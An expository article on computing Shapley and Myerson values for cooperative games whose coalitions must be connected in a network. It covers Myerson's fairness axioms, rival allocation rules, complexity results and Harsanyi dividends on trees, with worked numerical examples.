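# Computing Shapley and Myerson values when coalitions must be connected in a network

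## Cooperative games and the Shapley value when players sit on a network

Cooperative game theory studies players who can make binding agreements and how they should divide what they earn together. In a graph-restricted game, the players are the nodes of a network, and a group can work together only if the network connects its members, directly or through other members. The economist Roger Myerson introduced such games in 1977. They suit settings in which people or machines have only a few channels to one another. In *Algorithms for the Shapley and Myerson Values in Graph-restricted Games*, Skibski, Michalak and colleagues (2014) mention sensor networks, trade agreements and political alliances, and apply their own methods to find the most important members of a terrorist network.

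The Shapley value is the best-known rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, and the Myerson value is its counterpart for games on a network. Each is an average over all the groups that a player could join. The number of such groups doubles with every added player, so the formulas are short but can take years to evaluate. Much of the computer science research on these values is about ways to avoid going through every group.

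### Players, coalitions and worth

A cooperative game has players numbered from 1 to n and a function v that assigns a number to every set of players. Any such set is a coalition, including the empty set, a single player or everyone. The number v(S) is the worth of coalition S, which in most applications means what its members could earn by working together without anyone else. The worth of the empty set is always 0.

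Suppose three freelancers, players 1, 2 and 3, bid for jobs that each need at least two people, so anyone working alone earns nothing. Players 1 and 2 can earn 6 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 12, players 2 and 3 can earn 18, and all three can earn 24. Most of the theory assumes that the coalition of all players forms, so the remaining question is how the three should split the 24. An equal split would give each player 8, even though the two highest-earning pairs both include player 3.

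### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's answer, which Hart (2008) dates to 1953 in *Shapley Value*, is based on a player's marginal contribution, the change in a coalition's worth when that player joins. If players join one at a time, each player's marginal contribution depends on who is already there. Shapley's rule therefore credits each player with their average marginal contribution over every possible order of arrival, of which there are six for the freelancers.

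| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The Shapley values are therefore 5, 8 and 11. In symbols, with π running over the n! orders and P(π, i) standing for the set of players who arrive before player i in the order π:

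$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Bigl[v\bigl(P(\pi,i)\cup\{i\}\bigr)-v\bigl(P(\pi,i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

This sum contains a good deal of repetition. Player 1's contribution depends only on which players came earlier, and the order in which they came makes no difference. In the table, player 1 arrives last in two rows and adds 6 both times. Grouping the orders by the set S of earlier arrivals gives the second form of the value. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, where |S| is the number of members, and the players who come after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so

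$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Bigr]$$

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. For player 1 there are four of them: the empty set, {2}, {3} and {2,3}. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, player 1 adds 0, 6, 12 and 6 to them, and the total is again 5.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. The weights in the second formula correspond to first drawing a size between 0 and n − 1, with every size equally likely, and then drawing a coalition of that size from the other players. Giving every coalition the same chance would instead produce the Banzhaf index, which is 6, 9 and 12 for the freelancers. These add up to 27, more than the 24 there is to share, so Tarkowski, Michalak and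 colleagues (2018), in *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, consider the index unsuitable for dividing a payoff.

Shapley justified the rule by axioms. Four conditions single it out, and no other rule meets all of them:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of the coalition of everyone.
- Symmetry: a player's value depends on the player's role in the game and not on the player's name or number, so two players who contribute equally to every coalition receive the same.
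- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games and every coalition's worth in a third game is the sum of its worths in those two, then each player's value in the third game is the sum of the player's values in the other two.

The table shows efficiency, since every row adds up to 24. The changes in worth along a row start from 0 and end at the worth of all the players together. Shapley's own list had three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. His efficiency axiom applied to any set of players that by itself determines the worth of every coalition, so it already implied that players outside such a set receive nothing.

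### Coalitions on a network

So far any group of players could form, but a network restricts which groups can. A network, or graph, is a set of nodes, here the players, with links between some pairs of them. In the example used throughout, players 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, and player 4 is linked only to player 3.

The induced subgraph of a coalition consists of its players and every link between two of them. The coalition {1,2,3} induces a triangle, and {1,3,4} induces a chain with player 3 in the middle. Players cannot drop links, so each coalition has exactly one induced subgraph.

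A coalition is connected if a path joins any two of its members without leaving the coalition. Players 1 and 4 can reach each other through player 3, but {1,4} is still a disconnected coalition, since player 3 is not in it. The example network has 15 non-empty coalitions, and 12 of them are connected:

- one player: {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}
- two players: {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {3,4}
- three players: {1,2,3}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4}
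- everyone: {1,2,3,4}

The three disconnected coalitions are {1,4}, {2,4} and {1,2,4}. All of them contain player 4 and lack player 3.

The neighbours of a coalition S, written N(S), are the players outside S who are linked to at least one member of S. For example, N({1,2}) is {3}, N({3}) is {1,2,4}, and the coalition of everyone has no neighbours. When an outside player joins a connected coalition, it stays connected if and only if that player is a neighbour.

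A cut vertex is a player whose removal disconnects a connected coalition. Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues call such a player pivotal in *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games*. Player 3 is a cut vertex of {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} and {1,2,3,4}, but not of {1,2,3}, because players 1 and 2 are linked directly. Since a player's status depends on the coalition, an algorithm that relies on cut vertices has to find them afresh for each one.

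### What a disconnected coalition is worth

Some papers define a worth only for connected coalitions. Shapley's formula needs v(S) for every set of players, so the other coalitions need values too. Skibski and colleagues describe two ways to assign them.

Myerson's way is to let each connected part work on its own. A disconnected coalition splits into its connected parts, each as large as possible, and its worth is the sum of theirs. The outcome is the restricted game:

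$$v_G(S)=\sum_{K}v(K)\quad\text{where } K \text{ runs over the connected parts of } S$$

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game. Myerson also characterised it by axioms, one of which concerns what two players gain from a link between them. The other way to treat disconnected coalitions is to set their worth to 0, which gives the connectivity games that Amer and Giménez formalised in 2004. In the simplest connectivity games every connected coalition is worth 1, and in later versions its worth can be any function of its nodes and links.

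The coalition {1,2,4} is enough to distinguish the two. Suppose that, without a network, a coalition's worth is the square of its size, a function Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues also use in their illustrations. Then {1,2,4} would be worth 9 if its members could all cooperate. On the example network, its connected parts are {1,2} and {4}.

| | No network | Sum of the parts (Myerson) | Zero (connectivity game) |
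| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worth of {1,2} | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Worth of {1,2,4} | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Change when player 4 joins {1,2} | +5 | +1 | −4 |
| Worth of {1,2,3,4} | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Change when player 3 joins {1,2,4} | +7 | +11 | +16 |

Both conventions leave 16 to share among the four players, because the whole network is connected, and both credit player 3 with more than the 7 that the same arrival would bring without a network. They differ on player 4. Under Myerson's convention, a player who arrives with no link to the others adds only what that player is worth alone. In the connectivity game, the same arrival cancels the worth of players 1 and 2. Marginal contributions and players' values can therefore be negative in this game, even when all worths in the original game are positive and larger groups always do better. A negative share is awkward for dividing money but harmless if the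 only purpose is to rank the players.

Papers on connectivity games differ on the worth of a lone player. Michalak and colleagues count a lone player as a connected coalition worth 1, whereas *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs* (van der Zanden, Bodlaender and Hamers, 2022) follows a definition that makes it worth 0. In the simple 0-or-1 game, the axioms show that this choice does not affect the Shapley values. The difference between the two versions is itself a game, in which single players are worth 1 and all other coalitions 0. By symmetry all players have the same value in that game, and by efficiency the values add up to 0 when there are at least two players, so each value is 0. By additivity, the two versions therefore have the same Shapley values. When lone players can have different worths, this argument fails and the choice matters.

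### The size of the sum

With n players there are 2^n coalitions, counting the empty one. When there are many players, the second form of the Shapley value, which sums over coalitions, takes far less computation than the first, which averages over orders of arrival. Four players have 24 orders of arrival and 16 coalitions, but 36 players have about 3.7 × 10^41 orders and about 68.7 billion coalitions.

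Michalak and colleagues put the practical limit of this brute-force method at about 25 players. In a connectivity game, the method must also check whether each coalition is connected, which takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of players and links involved. They expected the computation to take weeks for a network of 36 people and 125 links. Those estimates date from 2013, and faster hardware raises the limit without removing it. A machine that processed a billion coalitions a second would need a little over a minute for 36 players, 13 days for 50, and more than 18,000 years for 69, the size of one network of the people involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001 that several of these papers study.

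If the worths are arbitrary numbers, a correct method must use all of them, because every coalition's worth has a nonzero weight in the formula and skipping one would give a wrong answer for some game. In a game on a network, the worths of the disconnected coalitions follow from the rest under either convention, so the game on the example network depends on 12 numbers instead of 15. The simplest connectivity games need no list of worths, since the network alone determines them. Whether such a short description also allows a short computation is a question for complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input.

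An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size, such as the square or cube. Doubling the input multiplies a cubic bound by 8. An algorithm that visits every coalition takes exponential time, so going from 36 players to 72 multiplies its work by 68.7 billion. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough test of what is feasible, but an algorithm whose bound has a very high power can be useless in practice, and an exponential one may work well on 20 players.

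The other term needed here is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"), which concerns counting. Many problems have solutions that are quick to check. For example, a quick way to test whether a set of players is connected is to start from one member and follow links inside the set. The class #P consists of the problems of counting all such solutions, for instance how many connected coalitions a network has. Counting solutions can be much harder than finding one. Any single player is a connected coalition, but that is little help in counting them all.

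A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in #P. Michalak and colleagues proved in 2013 that computing the Shapley value of a connectivity game is #P-hard, and they call efficient computation impossible. Van der Zanden and colleagues call the problem "(likely) intractable", which is more accurate because an efficient algorithm would exist if every counting problem in #P had one, though hardly any computer scientist expects this. The hardness result also applies only to exact algorithms that must work on every network. It does not rule out a fast exact method for networks of a favourable shape, or a good estimate for the others.

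## Myerson's value, 1977 to 1980

Suppose one person owns a left glove, another owns a right glove, and a matching pair sells for 1. The owners have never met, but a sales agent knows both and can arrange the deal. Casajus and Kohl (2013), in *CO-values*, use this example to show that a list of worths can leave out something important. A coalition that holds both gloves is worth 1 with or without the agent, so the agent is a null player, and the Shapley value gives each owner 1/2 and the agent nothing. But if the owners are linked only through the agent, a sale requires all three, and the Myerson value gives each of them 1/3.

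Myerson's 1977 paper *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* introduced the value and examined how payoffs should depend on which links exist. For a given game v, an allocation rule X assigns a payoff X_i(G) to each player i in every possible network G. Four players have six possible links and therefore 64 possible networks, so there are many rules to choose from. Myerson proved that two conditions determine a unique rule.

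### Component efficiency and fairness

The connected parts of the whole network are called its components. An allocation rule is component efficient if the members of every component C receive v(C) in total. The example network has a single component, so its four players divide v({1,2,3,4}). Without the link between players 3 and 4, players 1, 2 and 3 would divide v({1,2,3}), and player 4 would receive v({4}).

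Fairness concerns what a link does for the two players it joins. Write ij for the link between players i and j, and G − ij for the network without it. The rule X is fair if, for every network G and every link ij in it,

$$X_i(G)-X_i(G-ij)=X_j(G)-X_j(G-ij)$$

The two players joined by a link gain or lose the same amount from it. Their gains or losses need not add up to the whole change in worth, because a link can also raise or lower the payoffs of other players.

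Myerson proved that every game has exactly one allocation rule that is both component efficient and fair, the Myerson value μ_i(G) = φ_i(v_G).

### Why there is at most one such rule

The uniqueness proof uses only the two conditions. Suppose two different rules, X and Y, satisfy both. Among the networks on which they differ, let G be one with the fewest links. G has at least one link, because without links each player is a separate component and component efficiency fixes player i's payoff at v({i}).

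Now take any link ij in G. The network G − ij has fewer links than G, so X and Y agree on it. Fairness then gives

$$X_i(G)-X_j(G)=X_i(G-ij)-X_j(G-ij)=Y_i(G-ij)-Y_j(G-ij)=Y_i(G)-Y_j(G)$$

and therefore X_i(G) − Y_i(G) = X_j(G) − Y_j(G). The gap between the two rules is the same for both ends of the link. Following links from player to player, it must be the same number, say D, for every member of a component C. The sum of the gaps over C is |C| × D. It is also v(C) − v(C) = 0, because both rules pay the members of C exactly v(C) in total. So D is 0 in every component, and X and Y agree on G after all, which contradicts the choice of G.

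### Why the Myerson value satisfies both conditions

For fairness, compare the restricted games with and without a link ij:

$$z(S)=v_G(S)-v_{G-ij}(S)$$

Let z(S) be the worth of coalition S with the link between i and j, minus its worth without the link. A coalition that lacks i or j cannot use the link, so it has the same connected parts in both networks and z(S) = 0. If S contains neither player, then S ∪ {i} lacks j and S ∪ {j} lacks i, so z is 0 for both. Players i and j therefore contribute equally to every such coalition in the game z, and Shapley's symmetry axiom gives φ_i(z) = φ_j(z). By additivity, φ_i(z) is the difference between i's payoffs with and without the link, and the same holds for j. The link therefore changes both players' payoffs by the same amount, which is Myerson's fairness condition. Yamada, Matsubae and Akamatsu (2025), in *An Edge-Based Shapley Value for Supply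 Chain Network Analysis*, use this argument for a more general value. Casajus and Kohl reach the same result by pairing each order of arrival with the order in which i and j have swapped places.

In the game z, a coalition has zero worth unless it contains both i and j, so both are necessary players. Florian Navarro, in *Necessary players, Myerson fairness and the equal treatment of equals*, identifies a close relationship between fairness and an axiom requiring equal treatment of necessary players.

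Component efficiency holds because the restricted game is a sum of games, one for each component of the network. Every connected part of a coalition S lies inside a single component, so v_G(S) is the sum of v_G(S ∩ C) over all components C. In the game for C, players outside C are null players and receive nothing, so by efficiency the members of C share v_G(C), which equals v(C) because C is connected. By additivity, a player's value in the restricted game is the sum of their values in these games. Members of C receive nothing from the games of other components, so together they receive v(C).

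### The example network with squared sizes

Suppose again that a coalition in the example network is worth the square of its size. Without the network, all four players are interchangeable, so each receives 4 of the total of 16.

Player 4's Myerson value shows the difference the network makes. Player 4 adds 1 on arriving first, and also adds only 1 to {1}, {2} or {1,2}, where there is no link to use. Player 4 adds 3 to {3}, 5 to {1,3} or {2,3}, and 7 to {1,2,3}. The weights in Shapley's formula are 1/4 for the empty set, 1/12 for each coalition of one or two players and 1/4 for {1,2,3}, so the value is

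$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{12}(1+1+3)+\frac{1}{12}(1+5+5)+\frac{1}{4}\cdot 7=\frac{10}{3}$$

The same sum gives 11/3 for players 1 and 2 and 16/3 for player 3. Later methods compute these values from dividends or by summing over connected coalitions only. The table also gives the values with one link removed.

| | No restriction | Example network | Without link 3–4 | Without link 1–2 | Without link 1–3 |
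| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 | 4 | 11/3 | 3 | 10/3 | 19/6 |
| Player 2 | 4 | 11/3 | 3 | 10/3 | 29/6 |
| Player 3 | 4 | 16/3 | 3 | 6 | 29/6 |
| Player 4 | 4 | 10/3 | 1 | 10/3 | 19/6 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 16 |

Deleting link 3–4 lowers the values of players 3 and 4 by the same amount, 7/3, as fairness requires. Players 1 and 2 also lose 2/3 each, since they can no longer reach player 4. Deleting link 1–2 lowers the values of players 1 and 2 by 1/3 each but leaves the total unchanged, because the network stays connected. Their combined loss of 2/3 goes to player 3, whose value rises to 6 because the other three players are now connected only through player 3. Deleting link 1–3 lowers the values of players 1 and 3 by 1/2 each, and player 2 gains 7/6 because players 1 and 3 are now connected only through player 2.

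The uniqueness proof also gives a way to calculate the values. Suppose we know only the last three columns of the table. Fairness on link 3–4 makes player 3's value on the full network exceed player 4's by 3 − 1 = 2. Fairness on link 1–2 makes players 1 and 2 equal, and fairness on link 1–3 makes player 3's value exceed player 1's by 29/6 − 19/6 = 5/3. If player 1 receives a, the four values are a, a, a + 5/3 and a − 1/3. They add up to 16, so a = 11/3. This is no shortcut on a large network, because the values on each smaller network depend on those on even smaller networks.

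### Stability

Fairness guarantees that the two ends of a new link are affected equally, but it does not guarantee that they benefit. If every non-empty coalition is worth 1, two unconnected players receive 1 each, and linking them leaves 1 to share, so each loses 1/2. Myerson's stability result excludes such cases by assuming that the game is superadditive, meaning that two coalitions with no member in common are worth at least as much together as separately:

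$$v(S\cup T)\ge v(S)+v(T)\quad\text{whenever } S\cap T=\emptyset$$

In a superadditive game, neither of the two players whom a new link joins can lose from it.

The game z from the fairness proof is never negative, because adding link ij to a coalition either leaves its connected parts unchanged or merges two of them, which by superadditivity cannot lower the total. Since z is 0 for every coalition without i, player i's marginal contribution to any such coalition S is z(S ∪ {i}), which is also never negative. Player i's Shapley value in z is an average of these contributions, so it cannot be negative, and the same holds for j.

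The guarantee does not extend to other players. Squared sizes are superadditive, but adding link 1–2 to the network that lacks it lowers player 3's payoff from 6 to 16/3. With the link, the coalition {1,2} is worth 4 instead of 2, so player 3 adds less by joining it, since player 3 would have connected the other two anyway. Casajus and Kohl prove that in a superadditive game, the two players who form a link gain at least as much from it as any third player does.

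### Conferences and balanced contributions

Some groups, such as committees, talk only when everyone is present. Myerson's second paper, *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980), replaced links with conferences, which are sets of two or more players who might meet to plan together. A network is the special case in which every conference has two members. Two players are connected if they attend the same conference or if a chain of overlapping conferences joins them. A conference can take place only if all its members are available.

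Suppose a single conference of players 1, 2 and 3 replaces the triangle in the example network, and the link between 3 and 4 stays. Players 1 and 2 can no longer work as a pair, so {1,2} is worth 2 instead of 4. When a connected group is worth the square of its size, the payoffs become 4, 4, 5 and 3. Players 1 and 2 each gain 1/3 compared with the triangle, because the conference works only when all its members are present. Fairness also extends to conferences, so every member of a conference must gain the same amount from it. Without the conference of three, the payoffs would be 1, 1, 2 and 2, so each of its members gains 3.

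The 1980 paper also drops the assumption that players can transfer payoffs freely among themselves. A coalition then has a set of possible payoff combinations instead of a single worth. Myerson proved that there is still exactly one fair allocation rule, provided that each component reaches an outcome that its members cannot all improve on. When payoffs are transferable and every pair of players can talk, the rule gives the Shapley value, whether or not larger conferences are also allowed.

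This rule is also the only one with balanced contributions. Suppose player j walks out of every conference, and write Q for the collection of conferences and Q − j for the ones that remain. Myerson calls the resulting fall in i's payoff j's contribution to i, and the condition requires each player to contribute as much to the other as the other does in return:

$$X_i(Q)-X_i(Q-j)=X_j(Q)-X_j(Q-i)$$

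The two players do not need to share a conference. In the example network, players 1 and 4 have no direct link. If player 4 drops all its links, player 1's value falls from 11/3 to 3. If player 1 drops all its links, player 4 is left at the end of a chain of three players, and its value falls from 10/3 to 8/3. Each player therefore loses 2/3 when the other drops all its links.

Fairness follows from balanced contributions. Let S be a conference in Q that includes both i and j. If i withdraws from all its conferences, S ends too, so the same conferences remain whether we start from Q or Q − S. The same is true if j withdraws. By the condition above, X_i(Q) − X_j(Q) equals X_i(Q − j) − X_j(Q − i). Applying the condition to Q − S gives the same right-hand side, so the difference between i's and j's payoffs is the same with and without S. They therefore gain equally from S.

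Myerson tested the fair rule on a game by the economist Alvin Roth in which payoffs are not transferable. A player alone gets 0. Players 1 and 2 can get 1/2 each together, while player 3 can get 3/4 with either of them, leaving that partner 1/4. All three together can reach any average of these outcomes. Roth argued that players 1 and 2 should take 1/2 each. When everyone can confer, the rule gives players 1 and 2 5/12 each and gives 2/12 to player 3. Myerson defended this division by arguing that if player 2 stopped meeting player 3 while player 1 continued to, player 2 would drop to 1/4, so neither player 1 nor player 2 wants to be the first to stop. This argument holds only if players 1 and 2 decide separately. If they could commit to shutting out player 3 together, each would gain 1/12, and Roth's answer would look better.

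### The objection that the network is not fixed

The Myerson value is calculated only from the values of the network and of what remains of it when players leave, so potential links that are missing from the network do not affect anyone's payoff. Jackson (2003), in *Allocation Rules for Network Games*, objects that players can change the network in many applications, and that the alternative networks should then influence how value is divided.

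Jackson's argument uses a broader class of games, from Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in which worth depends on the links themselves and not only on who is connected. A simple example has three players in a chain, with player 2 in the middle. In one game, the only networks with any worth are link 1–2, link 2–3 and the two links together, each worth 1. In another, every network with at least one link is worth 1. The Myerson value on the chain is 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in both games. That is sensible in the first game, where no network has any worth without player 2. But in the second, any of the three could have been in the middle, and Jackson sees no reason for player 2 to receive four times as much as each of the others.

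Jackson also criticises both of Myerson's conditions. Suppose that only link 1–2 alone or link 2–3 alone produces a worth of 1. When link 1–2 forms, fairness requires players 1 and 2 to split the proceeds equally, although player 2 could have linked with player 3 instead and player 1 had no alternative. The best justification for component efficiency is that a component that received less than its worth would leave, but other groups may want to leave too. If any single link is worth 5/4, any two links are worth 2 and all three together are worth 0, players 1, 2 and 3 receive 1/2, 1 and 1/2 in the chain 1–2–3. Players 1 and 3 would do better to link with each other and receive 5/8 each.

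Jackson's proposed remedy is to set each coalition's worth to the most that any network among its members would produce, and then take the Shapley value. This gives every player 1/3 in the game where any link is worth 1, and leaves the division at 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the game that depends on player 2.

The objection is strong when firms are still choosing partners while they bargain over the profits. It is much weaker when the links are a record of who was in contact with whom and the purpose is to rank the people in the network, because the links they might have formed are then largely irrelevant.

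In 1988, Robert Aumann and Myerson kept Myerson's rule but modeled the choice of links separately, with a game in which players form links and then receive their Myerson values. In a superadditive game, a new link never hurts the two players it joins at the moment they form it, but players can have a reason to refuse a link if it would lead others to add more. Feinberg (1998), in *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*, constructed a weighted voting game in which a connected network with missing links is stable.

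### Rival rules

Other economists kept the network fixed but defined fairness differently. The position value, which Jackson traces to work by Meessen in 1988, treats the links as the players. Each link receives a Shapley value for what it adds to the other links, and the two nodes it connects split that value equally.

Herings, van der Laan and Talman (2005), in *The Component Fairness Solution for Cycle-free Graph Games*, proposed a rule for networks without cycles that later became the average tree solution. Choosing one player as the root turns the network into a hierarchy with everyone else below. Each player then receives the worth of the group containing that player and everyone below them, minus the worths of the separate branches directly below. The solution is the average of these payoffs over all choices of root. In place of fairness, it requires that when deleting a link splits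 a component in two, the members' average change in payoff is the same in both parts.

The example network has a cycle, but deleting link 1–2 turns it into a star with player 3 at the centre. With squared sizes, the three rules divide the 16 quite differently:

| Rule | Players 1, 2 and 4, each | Player 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Myerson value | 10/3 | 6 |
| Position value | 3 | 7 |
| Average tree solution | 5/2 | 17/2 |

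The main argument for the average tree solution is that it always lies in the core if the game is superadditive and the network has no cycles. The core is the set of divisions under which no connected group would do better alone. The Myerson value can fall outside it. If a coalition on the chain 1–2–3 is worth 1 when it contains player 2 and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise, the Myerson value gives players 1 and 2 only 5/6 between them, though they could get 1 without player 3. The average tree solution gives the whole 1 to player 2, which is the only division in the core. It is debatable whether this is better, since players 1 and 3 get nothing although player 2 needs one of them.

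The Myerson value is always in the core if the restricted game is convex, which means that a player never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Convexity of the original game is not enough. Casajus and Kohl give the example of four players in a ring, where players 1 and 4 are each linked to both 2 and 3. In the original game, a single player is worth 0 and a larger coalition is worth the square of its size. In the restricted game, player 1 adds 9 to {2,3}, which is worth 0 because players 2 and 3 are not linked, but only 7 to {2,3,4}.

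The average tree solution is also much easier to compute, because it needs one set of payoffs per player instead of one per order of arrival. It has not replaced the Myerson value, which applies to every network and also has a bargaining justification. In *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value*, Noemí Navarro and Andrés Perea (2001) describe a procedure that leads self-interested players to the Myerson value on trees, provided the game is strictly convex.

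### Recent uses

Kishishita (2026), in *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value*, models an election in which the parties' positions determine the network. Parties choose positions on a line from 0 to 1, voters choose the nearest party, and two parties can negotiate directly only if they are at most a distance d apart, where d is below 1/2. Each party wants the largest possible Myerson value in the game of forming a majority. With four parties, the only symmetric equilibrium has two of them at (1 − d)/2 and two at (1 + d)/2, so the pairs are exactly d apart, the largest distance at which they can negotiate directly. Reducing d, which makes negotiation harder, therefore moves the parties towards the centre.

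*An Edge-Based Shapley Value for Supply Chain Network Analysis* (Yamada and colleagues) assigns worths to sets of links to account for the volume and cost of each supply route. The resulting value includes the Myerson value as a special case and keeps fairness, but it loses component efficiency when separate components affect each other's worth. On seven artificial supply networks, removing the three firms this value ranked highest destroyed 93.4% of the supply value on average, compared with 88.1% for the three firms with the most links. The comparison somewhat favours the new value because its worths are calculated from the same supply quantities that the test measures.

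In special cases, the Myerson values on a tree can be computed without summing over coalitions. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), which models indirect speech, does this for a star by dividing the benefit of connecting two people equally among everyone on the path between them.

In *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns*, Ackölf and Sparks (2026) measured how much each of several databases contributes to a search for materials with particular electronic properties. They used conferences in Myerson's 1980 sense, so databases could combine only through a shared meeting, and two members of a three-way meeting could not combine through it without the third. Two databases that ranked the materials identically had equal Shapley values. When the meetings were taken into account, one was credited with 0.063 and the other with 0.028, on a scale where 1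 is a perfect ranking. The assumed structure can therefore matter a good deal, although these figures come from a single run.

In *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the players are language-model agents working together on a task, and the network is their pattern of communication. The choice of value made less difference here. Rankings of the agents by the Shapley value, the Myerson value and the Owen value (a variant for players who belong to teams) had average correlations between 0.76 and 1, where 1 means the same order. The systems had at most six agents, few enough to run every possible coalition and compute the values exactly.

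## Dividends, trees and generating functions, 1986 to 2014

To compute the values for larger groups, economists and mathematicians looked for games and networks that let them skip most of the computation. Their main tool was the dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in the late 1950s.

### Dividends

The dividend of a coalition is the part of its worth that none of its smaller subsets already accounts for. A single player's dividend is what that player is worth alone. For a larger coalition S, it is the worth of S minus the dividends of all its smaller non-empty subsets:

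$$\Delta_v(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S,\;T\neq\emptyset}\Delta_v(T)$$

The three freelancers from the first example earn nothing alone, so each pair's dividend equals its worth, which is 6 for {1,2}, 12 for {1,3} and 18 for {2,3}. These add up to 36, but all three together earn only 24, so the dividend of {1,2,3} is −12.

The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

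$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta_v(S)}{|S|}$$

Player 1 gets half of 6, half of 12 and a third of −12, which is 3 + 6 − 4 = 5, as in the table of arrival orders.

Tarkowski and colleagues describe a dividend as the synergy unique to a coalition, which its members achieve jointly and should therefore share evenly. The equal split also follows from Shapley's axioms. In a game where a coalition is worth c if it contains all of a non-empty coalition S, and 0 otherwise, players outside S are null players and receive nothing. The members of S are interchangeable, so they receive equal shares, which add up to c by efficiency. The worth of a coalition is the sum of the dividends of its non-empty subsets, so any game v is a sum of such games, one for each S, with c = Δ_v(S). By additivity, a player's Shapley value is therefore the sum of Δ_v(S)/|S| over all coalitions S that contain the player.

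Using dividends generally saves no computation, since there are as many dividends as non-empty coalitions. It helps when most dividends are zero. If a coalition is worth the square of its size, each single player has dividend 1, each pair has dividend 4 − 2 = 2, and each group of three has dividend 9 − 3 − 6 = 0. All larger coalitions also have dividend 0, because s² = s + 2 × s(s − 1)/2, and s(s − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among s players. With 100 players, only 5,050 of about 1.3 × 10^30 dividends are nonzero.

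### Why disconnected coalitions drop out

Myerson's restriction produces many more zeros. In the restricted game, every disconnected coalition has dividend 0.

Every disconnected coalition S has a dividend of 0. The worth of S is the sum of the worths of its connected parts, and each part's worth is the sum of the dividends of the subsets inside it. The dividends of the remaining subsets of S, including S itself, must therefore sum to 0. These subsets have members in two or more parts, so they are all disconnected. If S is a pair without a link, the only such subset is S itself, so its dividend is 0. The same then holds for disconnected coalitions of three players, then four, and so on. Baron, Béal and colleagues (2009), in *Average tree solutions and the distribution of Harsanyi dividends*, take this result from Bilbao, who also worked on several of the algorithms below.

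On the example network, 12 dividends remain. With squared sizes they are:

| Coalitions | Dividend of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four single players | 1 | 4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {3,4} | 2 | 8 |
| {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} | 2 | 4 |
| {1,2,3}, {1,2,3,4} | 0 | 0 |

Player 4 receives 1 on its own, half of the 2 from {3,4} and a third of the 2 from each of the two groups of three, which add up to the 10/3 found earlier.

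The pair {1,4} had a dividend of 2 in the original game and has none here. That 2 now belongs to {1,3,4}, because players 1 and 4 can produce it only when player 3 connects them.

### Trees

Owen (1986), in *Values of Graph-Restricted Games*, showed that when only connected coalitions can cooperate on a tree, the dividend of each coalition T moves to H(T), the smallest connected set that contains T. A tree is a connected network without cycles, so exactly one path joins any two players. H(T) therefore consists of T and everyone on the paths between its members.

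Consider again the game in which a coalition is worth c if it contains all of T. After the restriction, a coalition S is worth c only if one of its connected parts contains all of T, since otherwise the members of T cannot work together. On a tree this happens exactly when S contains H(T). The restricted game is therefore the same kind of game, with H(T) in place of T. The whole dividend moves from T to H(T), and the Myerson value is

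$$\mu_i=\sum_{T:\;i\in H(T)}\frac{\Delta_v(T)}{|H(T)|}$$

With squared sizes, each player has a dividend of 1 and each pair has a dividend of 2. In a star with player 3 as the hub and players 1, 2 and 4 as the leaves, the three pairs of hub and leaf are already connected, so each player in them gets 1. Each of the three pairs of leaves needs the hub to connect it, so its dividend moves to the group of three that includes the hub, and each member gets 2/3. The hub receives 1 + 3 + 3 × 2/3 = 6, and each leaf receives 1 + 1 + 2 × 2/3 = 10/3.

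A star with 99 leaves has more than 2^99 connected coalitions, so even listing only the connected ones would take too long to be practical. Owen's formula needs only the 5,050 nonzero dividends.

*Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* gives a special case as a "path-sharing rule". Each ordered pair of people t links apart produces δ^t, where δ is between 0 and 1, and everyone on the path between them, including the two ends, receives δ^t/(t + 1). Suppose two stars are joined by a link between their hubs. A leaf of one star and a leaf of the other are three links apart, with four people on the path. The pair counts once in each direction, so each of the four receives 2 × δ³/4 = δ³/2 from this pair. One leaf would lose the same amount if the other left, and the model uses this loss to measure one person's bargaining power over another.

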